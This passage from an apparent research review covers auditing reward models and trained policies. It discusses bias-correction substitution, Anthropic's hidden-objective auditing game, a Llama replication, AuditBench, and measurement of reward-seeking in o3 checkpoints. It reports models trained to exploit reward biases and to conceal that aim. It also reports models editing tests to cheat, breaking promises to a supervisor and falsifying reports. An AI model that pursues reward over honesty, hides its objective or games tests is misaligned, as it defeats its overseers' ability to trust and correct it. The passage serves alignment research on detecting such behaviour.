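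Let $\phi_i$ be the value of feature $i$, and let $g_i$ be its weight in the best linear fit on the audit distribution. A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these weights closer to zero. The standard example subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from the reward. A new fit on the same responses then gives that feature a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The corrected reward will therefore pass a repeat of the audit regardless of how a policy trained on it behaves.

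The paper compares the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. It classifies outcomes by whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
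| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the audit distribution the developer used to design it. A length correction fitted to human comparisons might work in a case where one fitted to an automated judge's comparisons overcorrects.

The paper's worked example uses three features, which for illustration can be length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters, so the true reward is $w$ times accuracy, while the proxy adds $a$ times length and $b$ times confidence. The starting model's responses follow a normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and confidence in those responses, and $\sigma$ the correlation between length and accuracy. Removing the reward for length then changes the trained policy's average confidence and true reward by

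$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}.$$

A reward for length also raises whatever accompanies length in the starting model's responses, and removing the length reward removes that effect. The table shows the result for made-up values, with $a$, $w$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
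|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, longer answers are more often right but sound less confident, perhaps because hedging adds words. Rewarding length had raised accuracy and held confidence down, so the correction lowers accuracy and raises confidence.

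All four rows use the same proxy, correction and test responses, and only the starting model differs. Any score calculated from the test responses must therefore be the same in every row, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response. This is the paper's impossibility theorem, which covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and distances such as EPIC, as long as researchers calculate them on a fixed audit distribution.

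Removing a feature usually narrows the spread of the scores, which creates a further problem. Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and the features are uncorrelated in both the audit and the starting model. Removing the length term then reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 1.12, and the trained policy's accuracy and confidence don't change. Rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread leaves every ranking intact but raises accuracy by 0.34 and confidence by 0.17, so the result of the correction changes from no effect to contaminated success.

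### A length penalty that raised confidence

To test the theory in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Skywork-V2-8B's scores minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{Skywork}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, with four random seeds for each. The table compares the average results for no penalty and the largest one.

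| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA has factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

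The proposed explanation is that hedges lengthen answers and reward models already tend to penalise hedging, so a policy rewarded for brevity gains in two ways by dropping them. This is plausible, but the 15-point loss of accuracy is larger than the 4-point rise in confidence, and the rise need not have caused the loss. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. Without the rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection under the paper's scheme.

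It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. The researchers fixed the penalties in advance without matching them to a measured preference for length, and Skywork-V2-8B already penalises verbose answers in mathematics, so the penalty may have strengthened a bias against length on some prompts. The experiment gives convincing reason for caution about length penalties, which developers do use, but it is a weaker test of a correction matched to the error.

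Correcting one feature does not necessarily change another that is correlated with it. The same researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, although the correlation gave reason to expect an increase.

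Shinoda and colleagues' results include another possible case of substitution. With GRM's labels, a simple length penalty shortened the trained Gemma model's answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. Huang and colleagues' method raised it to 0.62. With FsfairX's labels, neither correction increased exclamation marks, so the effect depends on the reward model.

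### Published corrections under a second test

*Reward Bias Substitution* also retests Huang and colleagues' calibration and the method of cancelling directions on five reward models, using best-of-$n$ sampling. Across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

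This can happen because a correlation across all responses mixes differences between prompts with differences within them. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point less. A policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, so only the differences within prompts affect its behaviour. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the calibration, and best-of-$n$ accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

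Cancelling a direction did better, improving results for four of the five reward models, but for the fifth the true reward fell.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five of them, including the two retested ones, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that policies improved but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to change. By the paper's standard, none showed that it had removed a bias without introducing another.

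### What evidence would be enough

A second theorem states that a researcher can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and all the listed features in the responses of both trained policies. This nearly restates the definitions, since the paper defines the outcomes by those same quantities. The practical advice, which is more useful, is to run best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run with the original and corrected rewards, and to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It also includes reporting how the correction changed the spread of the scores, and repeating the test with starting models from at least two families. Even then, researchers can rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

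Liu and colleagues nearly meet this standard. They trained policies from two families and measured quality, length, verbosity and sycophancy. The most obvious omission from their main results is a measure of confidence.

The impossibility theorem shows only that four starting models exist for which the same audit precedes four different outcomes, not that audits are usually misleading. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy under the penalty for drift, which a real run may not do. Most importantly, it holds the test responses fixed while the starting model changes. A developer who already has a starting model can sample its responses and reweight them under each reward. This estimates both trained policies, except for very rare behaviours, without training either.

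The definition of substitution is also broad. It includes any change in another unwanted feature, even an improvement, so a length correction that also reduced sycophancy would be a "contaminated" success. In the worked example, suppose the proxy gives no reward for confidence, so $b$ is zero. With $\rho = -0.5$, the reward for length lowers average confidence to −0.5, and removing that reward returns confidence to 0, its level in the starting model. This counts as a bias moving to confidence under the definition, although the corrected reward no longer affects confidence. Comparing the corrected policy with the starting model as well as with the uncorrected policy would distinguish a new bias from a return to the starting level.

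The earlier methods can therefore still support claims about scores. Fein and colleagues' edit nearly eliminated Skywork-V2-8B's hedging penalty on their test questions, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that result. The result also supports their view that the penalty lies largely along one direction. But the scores alone cannot support a claim that a policy trained on the edited reward will be better calibrated or more accurate.

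Planted errors would allow a stricter test of removal because researchers can save a copy of the reward model before planting the error. They could train a known bias into the model, have another team remove it, and compare the repaired model's scores with the saved copy's on responses with and without the attribute the bias targets. They could then train one policy on each model's reward. If the repair worked, the two policies should be about as similar as two policies trained on the saved copy with different random seeds, including in features that nobody thought to list.

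## What audits of the trained policy add

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus for lists, and two policies trained on it both fill their answers with lists. The first does so out of habit. The second does so because it has learned that lists earn a bonus, and it pursues whatever it believes will earn reward. Their responses are the same, so they get the same scores, and no test of the reward model can distinguish them. But if both policies learned of a second error, such as a bonus for emojis, the first would write as before while the second would start adding emojis.

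Removing the bonus for lists and retraining would probably fix the first policy, but the second would exploit the next error it learned about. Researchers have to examine the policy itself to find out which kind they have.

### A policy taught about invented biases

For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a policy of the second kind to see whether other researchers could recognise it. They listed 52 errors that reward models might make, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even for omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents that present these errors as facts, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five.

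The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases and new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. Anthropic argues that the only thing connecting these behaviours is the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly, so the model must be using them to get a high score.

The five held-out biases leave a gap in this argument because the same documents describe all 52 biases. The model could have learned to do whatever those documents mention, without any aim concerning reward. The new biases are a better test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe a version in which the prompt contains several news articles. One article attributes a preference, for example for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, Haiku's tendency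 to favour the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. This supports the claim of a general aim, although the effect is modest.

The researchers in this experiment planted an aim in a policy rather than an error in a reward model. The biases are fictional, and Anthropic does not claim that any real reward model has them. The auditors received no reward model, and they would have learned nothing about this policy by testing real ones for a bias toward chocolate.

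At first the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, so the researchers also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### How four teams investigated it

Four teams that did not know how the model had been trained then investigated it, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the biases.

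Three of the four teams succeeded once they found the very small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases there or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. That suggests data access was decisive, but if exactly one of four equally able teams fails, there is a one in four chance that it will be the team without data.

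The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until it found one that activated on documents about reward model biases. Anthropic first thought the method had extracted knowledge the model was hiding, but later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

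The autoencoder did better than text search when the starting point was the odd behaviour. While the model wrote a recipe with misplaced chocolate, features about reward model biases were active, whereas a text search using the recipe returned only other recipes. Switching those features on and off also showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate, and a text search cannot test for causes.

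Teams also had the model write in roles other than the assistant's. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that the model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a description of itself in the third person. An auditor would need about 190 samples with the first method, or about 20 with the second, for a 90% chance of at least one revealing sample.

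Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong. When a reward model learns from LMArena's votes to penalise refusals, for instance, its training data contains thousands of votes but no document describing the error.

Automated auditors can play the same game repeatedly, which people cannot do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a language model with tools for chatting, searching training data and reading internal features solved the game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, a set of ten would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right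 answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the policy on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained Llama on the same documents, then sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. This experiment also had no learned reward model, so a language model scored each answer by counting how many of the biases it exploited. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train Llama to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest.

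Llama exploited both the trained biases and the five held-out ones more often after this training, but the evidence that it acquired a general aim is weaker than for Haiku. In the test with news articles, it followed a preference attributed to a reward model only slightly more often than one attributed to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. It may be closer to a policy that carries out a list of behaviours described in its training data than to one that pursues reward.

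In a final stage, the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. Before this stage, an automated questioner could easily get it to confess. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the objective. The two methods of sampling from other roles, which had sometimes worked on Haiku, also failed.

The researchers still found a lead using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model. One of the 20 most active features was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as stating a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote, and also on the documents about biases. In the original Llama model, however, this feature is mainly active on chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes on text about machine learning.

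The researchers already knew the biases when they chose this feature, and they report no test of whether switching it off stops the exploitation. They also did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. An auditor who didn't know the biases might have dismissed it as a chemistry feature.

### How far results on planted policies carry over

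How researchers train a large policy affects how easy it is to audit, as it does for the small models with planted quirks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or agreeing with users who are wrong. An automated auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

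Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. For one model, they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The policy in the auditing game also learned about its biases from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a policy that learned an aim from reward alone.

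Some planted policies also produce written reasoning that reveals their bias. In Wang and colleagues' biased medical models, the more often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning, the more often an auditor without access to the model's internals identified it (correlation 0.79), but a real policy's output may never mention the reward.

If an auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspect training, comparing the two models can narrow the search. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text. After each piece of text $x$, they compare the scores $\ell$ that the two models give every possible next token $v$:

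$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x).$$

Auditors note which tokens' scores rose most at each position and count how often each token appears. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with hidden biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. Such a token is only a lead, because an auditor could not tell from "chocolate" alone that the bias concerns recipes or has anything to do with reward.

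### Measuring reward-seeking

In these audits, researchers looked for an aim that other researchers had planted. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces such an aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or any other process that scores the model. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers change the model's belief about what the grader rewards and record how much its behaviour changes.

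The researchers teach the model the grader's preference by training it further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that present the preference as a fact but never show a model acting on it. They avoid stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that the user wanted.

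Changing a single belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts to write comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies. The first learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another authority $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, the gap is

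$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A policy that writes comprehensions 90% of the time out of habit, regardless of its beliefs about the grader, has a gap of zero. A policy that follows the grader might write them 90% of the time in the first copy and 10% in the second, a gap of 80 percentage points. When averaging over several features, the researchers replace each rate with its log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, so that features with very high or low starting rates remain comparable.

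To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training of that version, which had learned its aim least well. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given if the method were faulty.

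A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The researchers then examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the documents set against the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the increase was probably not just due to later checkpoints absorbing the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets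 of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment was about honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
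| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

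This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, although it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. A small gap in another model would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had little effect on it. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Because the preferences in the documents are made up, the gap gives no information about errors in the reward that actually trained o3.

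### The two kinds of audit compared

The table compares what each kind of audit can contribute to the six questions about an error.

| Question | Audit of the reward model | Audit of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does an error exist? | Can find one before anyone trains a policy | Can find only errors that have affected the policy, and other training may have caused the same behaviour |
| What rule does it follow? | Can test any variation by scoring it | Can reveal what the policy believes about the reward, which may be false |
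| Where does the computation happen? | Can locate it in the reward model | Can locate the resulting behaviour, in a different network |
| Where did it come from? | Can retrain on altered preference data | Can search the policy's training data, if auditors have access to it |
| Will a policy exploit it? | Can only forecast, and needs the starting model | Can observe it directly, for this policy |
| Is it gone? | Can show that the scores have changed | Can show that the behaviour has changed |

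Auditing a reward model usually takes fewer resources than auditing the trained policy. *RewardExplainer* needed only 50 preference pairs per reward model to look for biases, while the coding-style measurements on o3 required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Kocher and colleagues note that some teams of human auditors failed to find the 52 biases even after tens of researcher-hours. A policy also changes throughout training, so the findings from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

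If a policy audit suggests that the reward has an error, researchers should test the reward model for it. Before its concealment training, the Llama policy explained its film recommendations by citing a fictional Oxford study of reward model biases from the synthetic documents. The explanation was right about the policy's training but wrong about reward models in general. Scoring answers with and without film recommendations would show whether a given reward model has the bias. The same check applies to unexplained habits, because a reward may be only part of the cause, as with the goblins.

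When auditors find an error in a reward model, they also need to check the policy's responses, because the policy may never have learned to exploit the error.

Developers who repair a reward model need to audit both the reward model and the trained policy. Højmark and colleagues argue that training a reward-seeking policy against bad behaviour may only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting. If so, correcting the reward model could improve every response that developers check without changing the policy's aim. Measuring the gap before and after the repair would test this. The researchers also suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could be an early sign that the grader rewards something the developers did not intend. They have not tested this use, and developers would still have to search the reward model for biases to identify the error.
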